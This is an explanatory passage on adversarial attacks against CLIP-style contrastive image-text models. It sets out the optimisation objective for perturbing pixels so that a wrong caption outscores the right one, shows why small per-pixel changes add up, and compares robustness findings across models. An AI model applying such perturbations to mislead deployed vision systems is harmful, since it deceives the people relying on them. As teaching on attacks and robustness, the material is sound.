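$$\max_{\delta}\; \langle v(x+\delta),u_{\text{wrong}}\rangle-\langle v(x+\delta),u_{\text{right}}\rangle,\qquad |\delta_i|\le\varepsilon$$

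The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the change to each pixel value small, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values, and the effects of changing them can add up. If changing a single value across its full range shifts the difference between the two captions' similarities to the image by only 0.0002, changing every value by 1/255 of its range could still shift that difference by about 0.12. That is enough to give the wrong caption the higher similarity if the right one starts at 0.30 and the wrong one at 0.22.

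The same arithmetic applies to an ordinary classifier, with class scores in place of similarities. Ordinary contrastive training doesn't include such attacks, so the encoder doesn't directly learn to resist them. The text encoder gives an attacker more freedom, because any phrase can serve as the wrong caption, whereas a classifier has a fixed list of classes.

Models that resist these attacks can also be less robust in other ways. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) measured how well 89 models classified images without the features that usually accompany a class. Networks trained to resist adversarial attacks had the lowest effective robustness, and CLIP had the highest. CLIP's advantage shrank considerably when the researchers trained a linear classifier on its frozen image encoder using ImageNet's labels, so its robustness depended on how the model used its features.
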